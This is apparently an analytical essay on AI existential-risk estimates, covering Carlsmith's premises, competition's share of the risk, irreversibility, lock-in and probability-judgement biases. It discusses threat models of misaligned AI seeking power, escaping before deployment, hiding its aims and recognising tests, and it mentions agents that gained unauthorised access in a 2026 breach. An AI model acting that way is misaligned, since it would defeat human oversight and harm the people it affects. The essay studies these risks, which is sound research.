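Carlsmith's section on "competition for power" is about misaligned AI systems competing with humans, and with one another, for money, computers, weapons and influence. Ending the race between companies would not end this separate contest once such systems were loose, although it might mean that fewer got loose or that people were better prepared.

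### The estimate without competition

Suppose a treaty allowed several companies to keep developing AI but ensured that none could gain by deploying a system early. As an illustration, suppose this lowered the fourth premise from 65% to 40% and the fifth from 40% to 25%. These two numbers are invented. The product becomes

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.020

The estimate falls from about 5% to about 2%. Competition's attributable share, the fraction of the risk that would disappear without it, is then about 62%. The other four premises cancel out of this calculation:

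1 − (0.40 × 0.25)/(0.65 × 0.40) ≈ 0.62

Someone certain that such systems would arrive by 2070 would therefore get the same share, as long as they agreed about the fourth and fifth premises. But the share changes a great deal under different assumptions about those two premises.

| What ending competition does | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Product | Competition's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
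| Nothing (Carlsmith's credences) | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Improves deployment and correction slightly | 40% | 60% | 35% | 4.1% | 19% |
| Improves both a lot (the illustration) | 40% | 40% | 25% | 2.0% | 62% |
| Also makes flawed systems less attractive | 30% | 40% | 25% | 1.5% | 71% |
| Improves deployment only | 40% | 40% | 40% | 3.2% | 38% |
| Improves deployment, but the remaining failures are harder to stop | 40% | 40% | 50% | 4.0% | 23% |
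| The same, but the remaining failures are much harder to stop | 40% | 40% | 65% | 5.1% | 0% |

The last two rows follow from the way each premise assumes the ones before it. Without a race, most developers who still caused a trillion dollars of damage would have taken care and failed anyway, perhaps because their systems were exceptionally good at hiding their aims. Such systems could be harder to stop than those that careless developers release in a hurry. Fewer failures would reach the fifth premise, but a larger fraction of them might end in disempowerment.

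A treaty would probably also slow AI down, which would lower the probability that the first premise holds by 2070. If that probability alone fell from 65% to 50%, the product would fall to 4.0%, but some of the risk would only have been postponed until after 2070. The table keeps the first premise at 65% to avoid counting this delay as a reduction in risk.

The way Carlsmith divides the argument could also matter. In an appendix, he gives a version with only three premises: such systems become possible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones (35%), and the misaligned ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%, but deployment and correction are now a single step. To reproduce a share of 62%, a forecaster would have to lower the 20% to about 8%. Someone who found 40% and 25% reasonable as separate answers might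 not have chosen 8% for the combined step.

In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger raised the broader worry that splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the total probability, because people are often reluctant to call any single step very likely. Carlsmith replied that treating an argument as one step can hide how many things have to go wrong. This dispute matters more for the total than for the share of it due to competition. If the method understates the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises by the same proportion with and without a race, the error cancels out of that share.

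Carlsmith also said in that discussion that the premises do not cover every way AI could take power. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, or a system might escape before anyone decided to deploy it. He thought cases where the second or third premise was false made up at most about half of the risk. Ending competition would do little to stop people from building a system out of curiosity, but it might prevent some escapes if developers had more time to secure their systems.

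### What other people's numbers imply

A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, later gave their own probabilities for the six premises. Carlsmith reported their May 2023 answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares their probabilities with his and with those of a more pessimistic reviewer of his report.

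| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Pessimistic reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 1% | 30% |

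The superforecasters' answers for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their figure for all six together was 1%. Like the medians in the 2020 survey, answers pooled from several people do not have to be consistent with each other in the way one person's do.

The superforecasters thought alignment was harder than Carlsmith did, but they were much more confident that people would prevent or contain the damage. They may have thought that competition would be weak, or that governments would step in despite it. The pessimistic reviewer's 90% and 80% are equally hard to interpret. He might expect competition to defeat every precaution, or he might think the technical problem is so hard that precautions would fail even without competition. Competition would account for much of his estimate in the first case and little of it in the second, but all six numbers would be the same.

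The same share also represents very different amounts of risk, depending on the total estimate. If competition accounted for 62% of the risk in every case, ending it would remove about 18 percentage points from the reviewer's estimate, 3 from Carlsmith's and less than 1 from the superforecasters'.

The reviewer also thought the premises encouraged readers to ask whether some particular system will disempower humanity, when safety requires that no developer ever deploys such a system. That is much harder to achieve when there are many developers. If he is right, Carlsmith's method makes it easy to underestimate the effect of competition, even though the report discusses it at length.

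Competition could affect fewer of the factors in a newer estimate, the 2.6% from the blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. It most clearly affects his 40% chance that people do not shut AI down after a near miss. If that chance were 20% without a race, the total would fall to 1.3%, and competition would account for half of the original estimate. Competition could also affect his 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents. If an agreement reduced this to 60% as well, the total would fall to about 0.9%, and competition's share would rise to two-thirds.

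### Competition as a safeguard

All these calculations assume that competition does more harm than good. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that competition would make a takeover less likely in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review for Open Philanthropy. He saw society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. Amazon, for example, is powerful and does not share all of society's aims, yet society manages to direct it more or less towards them. He expected a misaligned AI to face many other AI systems that people could use against it. American and Chinese military systems, for instance, would have orders to fight each other, so they would be unlikely to join forces against humans.

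Carlsmith replied that AI systems could hold one another in check without protecting people. He imagined several powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. None can defeat the rest, but humans are too weak to compete with any of them and so lose power. Chimpanzees are in a similar position today, since no single human rules the world but humans as a group decide what happens to chimpanzees.

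He also doubted that the systems would fail independently. If nobody knows how to align them, every developer who builds one will build a misaligned one. A government that wants its military AI to win also has a reason to give it more resources and freedom to act. Rivalry between states could therefore weaken human control even while it kept their AI systems apart.

Aschenbrenner's evidence that competition is often weak is harder to dismiss. In 2020 no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. He thought such trials could have brought a vaccine forward by six months or more and given the country that ran them a huge advantage, but governments were too cautious to try. Carlsmith agreed that this caution was encouraging, but pointed out that scientists have also done gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more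 dangerous. The vaccine example is also less relevant to companies than to governments, because an AI company that delays a product may lose customers to a rival, a risk regulators don't face when they delay a trial.

If Aschenbrenner is even partly right, how a race ends matters. A treaty between independent developers would keep some of the checks he describes. Merging all the developers into one project would remove them, which is another reason the probability of the fifth premise might rise. A merger could therefore reduce accidents and still leave the total risk unchanged.

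### Whether the takeover label hides competition

Critics can reasonably say that the label "misaligned takeover" hides a structural cause. In the illustration, more than three of Carlsmith's five percentage points would disappear if competition ended, but none of his premises mentions competition, and a reader who sees only the final figure would not know that competition contributes to it. Shorter versions of the argument leave out even more. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) restates it in four steps: AI systems become capable enough, they develop misaligned goals, they seek power, and humanity loses power for good. The decision to deploy a dangerous system, where competition matters most in Carlsmith's version, is no longer a step. Hadshar mentions interactions between many agents in a footnote, as a separate route to catastrophe.

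Defenders can reply that takeover estimates already include competition. Carlsmith cites it in explaining his credence in the third premise, and he supports the fourth by saying that less responsible developers will pressure others to follow "or get left behind". A forecaster who accepted his 5% and then added three percentage points for competition between developers would count the same futures twice. On this view, the critics have identified a cause that the label leaves out, but the estimates already include the risk from it.

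The defenders are right that estimates of the total risk of takeover already count competitive pressure, at least in a report as careful as Carlsmith's. Their reply does not cover futures without a misaligned takeover, such as a war between states that use obedient AI, because he excluded these. A forecaster who gives only a single number may also have thought much less about competition than Carlsmith did. The critics are right about the label, since a reader cannot tell from the number alone how much the risk would change if the race ended.

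Relabelling the risk as structural would also hide the race model's assumption that safe systems take longer to build. If aligned systems were as cheap, quick to build and capable as misaligned ones, even an intense race to deploy them would not end in a misaligned takeover. It could still end in a war or a dictatorship, because an aligned system may serve people with bad aims.

If research lowered the probability of Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 10%, the product of his premises would fall to about 1.3%, even if competition stayed as fierce. If that probability fell to zero, so would the whole estimate. All of this risk is therefore attributable to misalignment, compared with 62% to competition in the illustration. Calling the same futures "race scenarios" leaves out the technical problem that makes the race so dangerous.

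Evidence about the technical problem has also changed. Hadshar wrote in 2023 that there were no public examples of AI systems seeking power in misaligned ways. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 comes close to one, because the agents gained access as a means to some other end, as Carlsmith's argument predicts. The damage was far below his trillion-dollar threshold. The pauses that followed are some evidence that developers respond to warnings, which Carlsmith gave as one reason the fourth premise might be false.

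### When the label changes the remedy

The label matters in practice when people use it to decide what to fund. Suppose a funder can support either research that would lower the probability of the third premise from 40% to 30%, or work on an agreement that would lower the fourth from 65% to 55% and the fifth from 40% to 35%.

| Funded work | Product | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.1% | 0 |
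| Alignment research | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| Agreement between developers | 3.8% | 1.3 |
| Both | 2.9% | 2.3 |

The two projects are about equally good in this example, so the funder should choose whichever is cheaper or more likely to succeed. A funder who goes by the label alone may never consider one of them. Doing both would reduce the risk by slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, because those effects overlap.

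Readers of the whole argument are less likely to make this mistake. Carlsmith says an adequate response to failures would probably have to address at least one of three things: the difficulty of alignment, the incentives to deploy risky systems, and the number of people able to take the risk. Only the first is a purely technical problem, although he describes his subject as misaligned AI.

The choice also depends on whether more time would help. Aschenbrenner asked how much of the risk comes from problems that researchers could solve with a few extra decades of work, and how much would remain regardless. Carlsmith agreed the question was important but considered it outside the scope of his report. If five more years of research would make alignment easy, a temporary agreement to slow down could help a great deal, mainly by allowing that technical progress. If researchers made no progress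 in that time, developers would face the same danger when the agreement ended, and only a lasting limit on what they build would help.

Some remedies make sense under either label. One is a law forbidding companies to deploy any system that fails a reliable test for misaligned power-seeking. Researchers would have to invent the test, which may be very difficult if capable systems can recognise that they are being tested. Governments would then have to apply it to every developer, so that none gained an advantage by skipping it.

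## Whether takeover deserves more weight because it cannot be undone

For most products, a safety test that worked nine times out of ten would be tolerable, because regulators could study the failures and improve the test. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that AI developers may not get this opportunity. He expected a superintelligent AI to resist any attempt to change its final goals once it was running. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of the book, explains that people would therefore have only one chance to give it the right goals.

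Carlsmith makes the same point by comparing AI failures with those of other technologies. When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. Power-seeking AI systems would try to do both, and they might plan better than the people opposing them.

Ord's version applies to existential catastrophes in general. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that humanity has done well by trial and error, since people can work out what went wrong and the memory of a disaster creates the political will to change things. That approach can't work for an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have no chance to try again.

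By contrast, societies have reversed many structural harms. They have banned child labour, broken up monopolies and replaced dictatorships. A forecaster could therefore think structural harm is much more likely than takeover and still be right to worry more about takeover.

### Definition, value and fact

This defence combines a definition, a value judgement and a claim of fact. The definition is that an existential catastrophe must be permanent. Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he lists extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The definition alone does not justify giving takeover more weight, because a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove also meets it.

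Giving takeover more weight because it is irreversible can count irreversibility twice. Researchers in the 2020 survey were asked to suppose that an existential catastrophe had already happened, and Carlsmith's fifth premise requires that humanity lose power permanently, so takeover's share in such estimates is already a share of permanent outcomes.

The definition can be read in more than one way. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge a catastrophe by its actual outcome or by the prospects at the time, and whether to measure those prospects by expected value or by potential. Suppose a new world dictatorship has a 90% chance of lasting forever. If we judge by expected value, the catastrophe has already happened. If we judge by the outcome, we can't tell yet. If we judge by potential, meaning that a good future is still possible, it has not happened,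 because people might escape. Human extinction is a catastrophe under all three readings, so forecasters will probably record it more consistently than a dictatorship.

The value judgement is that permanent outcomes matter far more than temporary ones, and one can reject it while accepting the definition. Ord thinks future people count as much as people alive today, and there could be a great many of them, since a typical species in our position would have about a million years left. On this view, even long delays matter little. Ord estimates that each year of delay reduces the number of galaxies we could reach by about one five-billionth, so a disaster that set humanity back a thousand years and had no other lasting effect would reduce it by about one five-millionth.

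The claim that people do recover from structural harms is factual, and it needs separate evidence because neither the definition nor the value judgement supports it.

### The arithmetic of recovery

A common way to measure a risk, which Kasirzadeh lists among several, is to multiply its probability by its consequences. For long-run losses, the consequences have two parts:

expected long-run loss = probability × chance of no recovery × share of value lost

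Suppose that misaligned takeover has a 5% chance of happening and a 95% chance of being permanent if it does, while some structural harm has a 30% chance of happening and a 10% chance of being permanent if it does. If a permanent case of either would destroy all of the future's value, the expected loss is 4.75% of that value from takeover and 3% from the structural harm, even though the structural harm is six times as likely. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the order.

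| Assumption | Takeover | Structural harm |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.75% | 3% |
| Structural harm has a 5% chance of no recovery | 4.75% | 1.5% |
| Structural harm has a 16% chance of no recovery | 4.75% | 4.8% |
| Structural harm has a 30% chance of no recovery | 4.75% | 9% |
| Takeover destroys only 60% of the value | 2.85% | 3% |

The order changes when the chance of not recovering from structural harm passes 4.75/30, or about 16%. Few people could say with confidence whether that chance is 10% or 20%.

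The 95% chance of no recovery is easy to accept if "takeover" means lasting control, because attempts that people defeat don't count. But the 5% probability of takeover then includes the uncertainty about whether people would defeat an attempt. Someone who counted every serious attempt might give a probability of 20% and a 24% chance of no recovery, which comes to almost the same score. Takeover looks uniquely permanent partly because the comparison includes only successful takeovers but every kind of structural harm, even mild ones.

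Carlsmith also warns against assuming that the more intelligent side always ends up in control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Humans can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

The formula works best with estimates that count a harm whether or not it lasts, such as those of Saeri and colleagues. Their experts thought misalignment and concentration of power almost equally likely to cause catastrophic harm, so which of the two ranked higher would depend almost entirely on how likely people were to recover from each and how much they would lose if they didn't.

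The formula leaves out everything people suffer before they recover. A war that killed a hundred million people and left no permanent damage would score zero, which is a good reason not to use this score alone to set priorities.

### What past recoveries can show

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives the optimistic reading of history, in which writing, the printing press, industrialisation and the internet were all disruptive but became governable as people developed new norms, standards and institutions. Jedlička likewise stresses human choice, using Alex Roland's image of technology as a door that inventors open, leaving people to decide whether to go through it.

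Four successes are too few to put the chance of failure safely below 16%, the point at which the order changes. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate that chance from a short record. If one starts with no idea how common failure is and then sees *n* successes in a row, the rule puts the chance that the next case fails at 1/(*n* + 2). This is 1/6, or about 17%, after four successes and about 8% after ten. The rule treats all the transitions as comparable, which they are not, so it can't give the real probability for AI.

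Something can also be "governable" without being reversed. Dafoe's essay for the Future of Humanity Institute describes the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control. General Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, almost stopped the most serious plan, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. The attempt failed, and several states still have nuclear weapons, but governments have so far managed the danger of nuclear war without removing it.

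Humanity as a whole may also recover when particular peoples do not. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critique of Bostrom, argues that those who commit genocide seek to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human. On that view, genocide fits Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk. Most forecasters would not classify it that way, since the survivors' descendants may still have a good future, but the argument is a useful correction to the claim that societies usually recover.

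The optimistic reading has a bigger problem, which is that past recoveries depended on people having some power to force a change, and they could lose that power through gradual disempowerment. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines the possibility that human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Even if the bad outcome is unlikely, the history of industrialisation is a poor guide to how easily people could reverse it, because factory owners always needed workers and the owners of human-level AI might not.

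### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Lock-in is the main challenge to the claim that structural harms are recoverable. The EA Forum's *Dystopia* explains that Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. A dystopia is enforced if some inhabitants want it, undesired if none do, and desired if most do.

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts the best-known enforced dystopia, and North Korea is arguably a stable local one. Ord calls the global version "a world in chains". Dictatorships have ended in several ways, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes developments that could block each of those ways.

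| How a dictatorship can end | Example | What advanced AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Its supporters turn against it | Army officers overthrew Portugal's regime in 1974 | AI supporters could stay loyal permanently |
| A successor changes course | Spain became a democracy after Franco died | Rulers could make binding commitments that last indefinitely |
| Other states defeat it | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 | One country or coalition could outgrow the rest of the world combined |
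| The population rejects it | Protests helped end communist rule in East Germany in 1989 | Rulers could shape the preferences of later generations |

A dictator would need all of these changes, or enough of them to survive for an extremely long time. He would also need loyal AI. If he failed to align it, the AI might take over instead. Progress on alignment could therefore reduce the risk of AI takeover while making stable dictatorship easier.

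In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky describes lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his main discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". If nobody has a good argument that societies can become this stable, it is reasonable to assign a low probability to permanent dictatorship.

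An AI takeover might not be permanent either. Greenblatt expects some humans to survive most AI takeovers, and in those cases the loss is permanent only if the AI systems keep control. A forecaster who gives an AI takeover a 95% chance of being permanent, but a dictatorship run with loyal AI only 10%, has to explain the difference. Human rulers age, quarrel and sometimes change their minds, which could explain part of it. But loyal AI would remove some of these weaknesses, so the gap should probably be smaller.

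An undesired dystopia can exist without a dictator. In an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but anyone who disobeys is killed. Dafoe's value erosion between competing countries is similar. Advanced AI could make such situations harder to leave if states used it to make irrevocable threats, such as a promise to retaliate even if doing so would badly harm them.

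Competitors could escape this kind of trap if they made an agreement they could enforce, or if defence became so much stronger than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. A world government could also end the competition, but if it became a dictatorship, it would have no foreign rivals to remove it.

Carlsmith's contrast between passive damage and an active opponent is useful, but it does not neatly separate structural harm from takeover. In Alexander's example, nobody wants to keep the system, so citizens might end it quickly if they found a safe way to act together. But in an enforced dystopia, the rulers would fight back, as a hostile AI would.

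Bostrom's example of a desired dystopia is a technologically advanced civilisation in which nobody is conscious. It could arise if people handed more and more of their activity to AI agents or digital copies of themselves that turned out to have no experiences. The inhabitants might insist that their lives were worth living, so nobody would try to reverse the change. Recovery could therefore be very unlikely even without coercion.

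Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on one's moral theory. Someone who thinks that well-being requires consciousness and that good lives should continue would see it as a terrible loss, but someone concerned mainly with preventing suffering might not. A classical utilitarian might even consider a world where everyone lives forever as well as the most privileged people do today a dystopia, because much better lives would have been possible. The share of value lost in the formula is therefore partly a moral judgement, and two forecasters who expect the same future may disagree about it.

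### Recovery from collapse

In Ord's example of an unrecoverable collapse, a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild civilisation and have to live as foragers. This condition is hard to meet, because if many people survived, the population could eventually recover. If 99% of eight billion people died, 80 million would remain. Growing by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 460 years. At 0.1% a year it would take about 4,600 years, which is still short compared with a million years.

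Such growth isn't guaranteed, however. In a Malthusian model, where the food supply limits the population, survivors have more land each and raise more children until the population returns to its old level. In other standard economic models, parents' choices about family size don't bring the population back to that level, so the loss can persist. Europe recovered from the Black Death, but its survivors already knew how to farm without electricity or imported fertiliser, and survivors of a modern catastrophe might not. A population that did recover might also have a worse government than before.

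No modern global civilisation has collapsed, so we have no direct evidence about how one would recover. Ord says that measuring a 1% chance properly might require at least a thousand trials. Forecasters have to rely on partial comparisons and their own judgement, so a confident estimate of either 1% or 30% would be hard to justify.

### How recoverable harms can lead to permanent ones

Even if societies can recover from a structural harm, something permanent may happen before they do. Ord discusses risk factors for this reason. He observes that people usually divide existential risks into separate categories, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, and treat work on broader problems as a different kind of project. He measures a risk factor by its attributable share, which he estimates for great-power war.

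A war can raise existential risk long after the fighting stops. The atomic bomb was developed during the Second World War and remains a danger, although people have recovered from the war itself. Ord gives climate change as an example of a danger whose indirect effects may exceed its direct ones. He finds it hard to see how even severe warming would destroy humanity, though he is at most about 99% sure that humanity would survive. But a century of disputes over who should do what about the climate would leave countries less prepared for other dangers. Mass unemployment caused by AI could do similar damage if it led frightened populations to support a new totalitarian movement.

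Dafoe adds that AI could make war more likely even if no one wants to conquer anything. If AI is about to make one state much stronger, that state cannot convincingly promise to keep today's bargains once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. Such a war could end in a few years but leave both sides deploying untested AI.

The earlier example can include such effects. Suppose takeover has a probability of 2% if the structural harm never happens and 12% if it does. Since the harm has a probability of 30%, the overall probability of takeover is still 5%:

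0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 12% = 5%

Preventing the structural harm would then remove its own score of 3% and also lower the probability of takeover by three percentage points. Because takeover has a 95% chance of no recovery, that reduction would remove another 2.85%.

| What people prevent | Takeover score | Structural score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.75% | 3% | 7.75% |
| Structural harm | 1.9% | 3% → 0% | 1.9% |
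| Takeover | 4.75% → 0% | 3% | 3% |

Takeover has the higher score, but preventing the structural harm would reduce the total by more. About 90% of structural harms in this example are not permanent in themselves, so a forecaster who dismissed them as recoverable would miss much of their importance.

The calculation assumes that the structural harm causes the extra risk of takeover, but the two could have a common cause. Very fast progress in AI could both put people out of work and produce systems that nobody can control. Takeover would then be more common in futures with mass unemployment, but finding everyone a job would hardly reduce the risk. A structural harm could even lower the risk of takeover for a while, for example if an economic crash left companies unable to pay for large training runs. Because almost any social problem could otherwise count as an AI risk, critics who cite risk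 factors have to explain how the harm leads to the permanent outcome and roughly how strong the effect is.

### Objections to weighting by the far future

Some people reject the formula's value judgement. If only people alive today count, it matters much less whether a harm lasts forty years or forever, because most of them would not live to see the difference. In the example, structural harm is six times as likely as takeover, so takeover would come first only if it were more than six times as bad for people now living. A takeover that killed everyone could well be that bad, but one that left most people alive and comfortable might not be.

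Takeover is a concern for people alive today as well as for distant generations. Carlsmith chose 2070 as the date for his forecast partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Considering the far future greatly strengthens the case for giving takeover more weight, but someone who ignores it still has a reason to avoid being killed or permanently losing power.

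Some philosophers who care about the future hold that adding happy lives does not make the world better, whereas adding miserable ones makes it worse. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* points out that people with this view might still want to reduce existential risk, but would focus more on dystopias than on extinction. A lasting dictatorship full of suffering could then deserve more weight than a takeover that ended humanity quickly. Permanence would still matter a great deal on this view, but it would no longer be a reason to give takeover in particular more weight.

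There is also the political question of whose values should decide. *Democratising Risk* notes that existential risk studies is still a relatively small field. Its members' ideas about humanity's potential may differ from those of the people whose future they discuss. Ord himself complains that future generations have no say at all. He suggests that ombudspersons could represent them, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. But these representatives would have to guess what future people would want, and they might impose their own views instead.

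Ord also recognises that the one-chance argument can lead to overreaction. Institutions that believe they must never fail may become so protective that they damage humanity's potential in another way. Suppose a world government cut takeover's score from 4.75% to 1% by banning dangerous AI projects, but had a 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship, which would then have a 50% chance of being permanent. If a permanent dictatorship destroyed all of the future's value, this risk would add 5 percentage points, more than the 3.75 the ban removed.

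## Whether risks with a clear causal story get higher probabilities

In his 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe suggested that people who worry about existential risk often prioritise the scenario of a superintelligent agent, probably because it offers "novel, concrete, and causally proximate" ways for humans to lose all power. A danger is causally proximate when few steps separate the cause from the harm. An AI system that seizes power grids is close to the catastrophe, whereas a sensor that makes nuclear forces easier to find is several steps away from a war.

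Dafoe was explaining what people choose to work on, and he gave no evidence for his explanation. Critics of estimates that put much of the risk on AI takeover have to show something stronger, that forecasters overestimate the probability of risks they can tell as a story and underestimate the probability of diffuse ones, which come from many small causes in no fixed order. Psychologists have studied related errors since the 1970s, mostly by asking people about subjects such as car breakdowns and causes of death.

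### Causes missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree for a car that fails to start and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six branches, such as battery and fuel problems, plus a seventh for "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and results.

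Other participants saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. Their instructions included a warning that the list was probably incomplete. If they had noticed the missing branches, they would have added those branches' share to "other".

| Group that saw a shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | Consistent answer for "other" | Actual answer | Part of the missing share that people moved |
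|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to missing causes as the students were. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students who saw the same tree moved only 16%. Expertise may have helped, though the groups were small. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall, so leaving out a cause can lower the total estimate as well as distort the shares.

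Suppose a forecaster who saw every cause listed would attribute 40% of AI risk to takeover, 10% to misuse, 40% to several structural causes and 10% to "other". If a questionnaire leaves out the structural causes, she should give 50% to "other". If she adjusted "other" only as much as the first group of students did, and divided the rest between takeover and misuse in their original 4:1 ratio, takeover would rise from 40% to 67%. At the mechanics' rate of adjustment, it would rise to 59%.

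An important limitation of the experiment is that the "consistent" answers come from other participants, not from records of why cars fail to start. People who saw the full tree may have overestimated some branches because the tree mentioned them. The results show that the answers depend on the list, but not which list produces more accurate answers.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, test three explanations for the same shortfall. People may fail to think of the missing causes, count them under a branch that is still there, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. In an AI questionnaire, the first would be a bias, the second a difference in classification, and the third could be reasonable if the designers knew the field well.

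Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. This complicates the claim about stories, because it suggests that giving a risk its own row, or several, matters more than describing it fully.

### Descriptions and details

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is

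*s*(*A*)/(*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Naming the specific possibilities a description covers, which the theory calls unpacking, tends to increase the description's support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Unpacking a hypothesis therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

For example, suppose "takeover" has a support of 3 and "any other AI catastrophe" has a support of 1. If a questionnaire instead names war, dictatorship and gradual disempowerment, each of them might have a support of 1. If it divides takeover into a sudden and a slow version, each might have a support of 2. The forecaster's judged probability of takeover, given a catastrophe, would then depend on the wording:

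| | Other catastrophes described together | Other catastrophes named separately |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover described as one scenario | 75% | 50% |
| Takeover described as two scenarios | 80% | 57% |

Tversky and Koehler report that experiments confirmed their theory's main predictions, and that the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking forecasters to imagine 100 futures might therefore help, though probably not enough, since the fault-tree question already asked about 100 failures. The theory also implies that the probabilities people give to two complementary hypotheses add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that.

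A specific description can even seem more likely than a general one that includes it. This breaks the conjunction rule, which says that *A* and *B* together cannot be more probable than *B* alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students a minute to list seven-letter words. On average, they listed 6.4 words ending in "ing" but 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Students' median estimates of how many such words four pages of a novel would contain were 13.4 and 4.7, respectively.

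In their best-known problem, participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned about discrimination as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Doctoral students with advanced training in probability made the same mistake.

The more detailed description ranked higher on average even when no participant saw both. This can't be explained by participants taking "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, though some who saw both descriptions may have read it that way, and their ranking would then not be a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman also report violations of the conjunction rule by experts and in political forecasting.

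A forecaster would break the conjunction rule by giving a higher probability to "a takeover after two companies race to release their systems" than to "a takeover". Ranking takeover above gradual disempowerment does not break the rule, because neither includes the other. Giving takeover a large share of the risk is therefore not by itself a sign of the fallacy. Forecasters can make the same error with detailed structural stories. Kasirzadeh's scenario of blackouts, riots and regional wars may seem more plausible because each event leads naturally to the next, even though each added event makes the sequence less likely.

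### Dramatic and undramatic deaths

The research closest to Dafoe's suggestion concerns causes of death. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes kill and compared their answers with the number of deaths from each in the United States every year.

| Cause | Actual deaths | Judged deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 112,750 | 88,879 |
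| All disease | 1,740,450 | 88,838 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 |

Disease killed about 15 times as many people as accidents, but participants thought the two killed equally many. The causes of death they underestimated most tended to be unspectacular, kill one person at a time and be common in nonfatal form. Many structural harms are similar, since a lost job or a badly informed voter rarely makes the news.

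Newspapers had the same bias as the participants. Two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Even among causes that killed equally often, participants gave higher estimates for those the newspapers reported more (partial correlations of 0.89 and 0.85). The newspapers may have influenced their readers, or both may have shared an idea of what is important. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that participants couldn't correct such biases when told to avoid them, so a warning at the top of an AI survey would probably achieve little.

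However, these participants were not specialists, and AI researchers have spent far longer thinking about the risks they estimate. Psychologists could also check the participants' estimates against records of how people die. There are no comparable records of civilisations losing control of AI, so estimates of that risk can't be checked in the same way.

### Evidence from AI researchers

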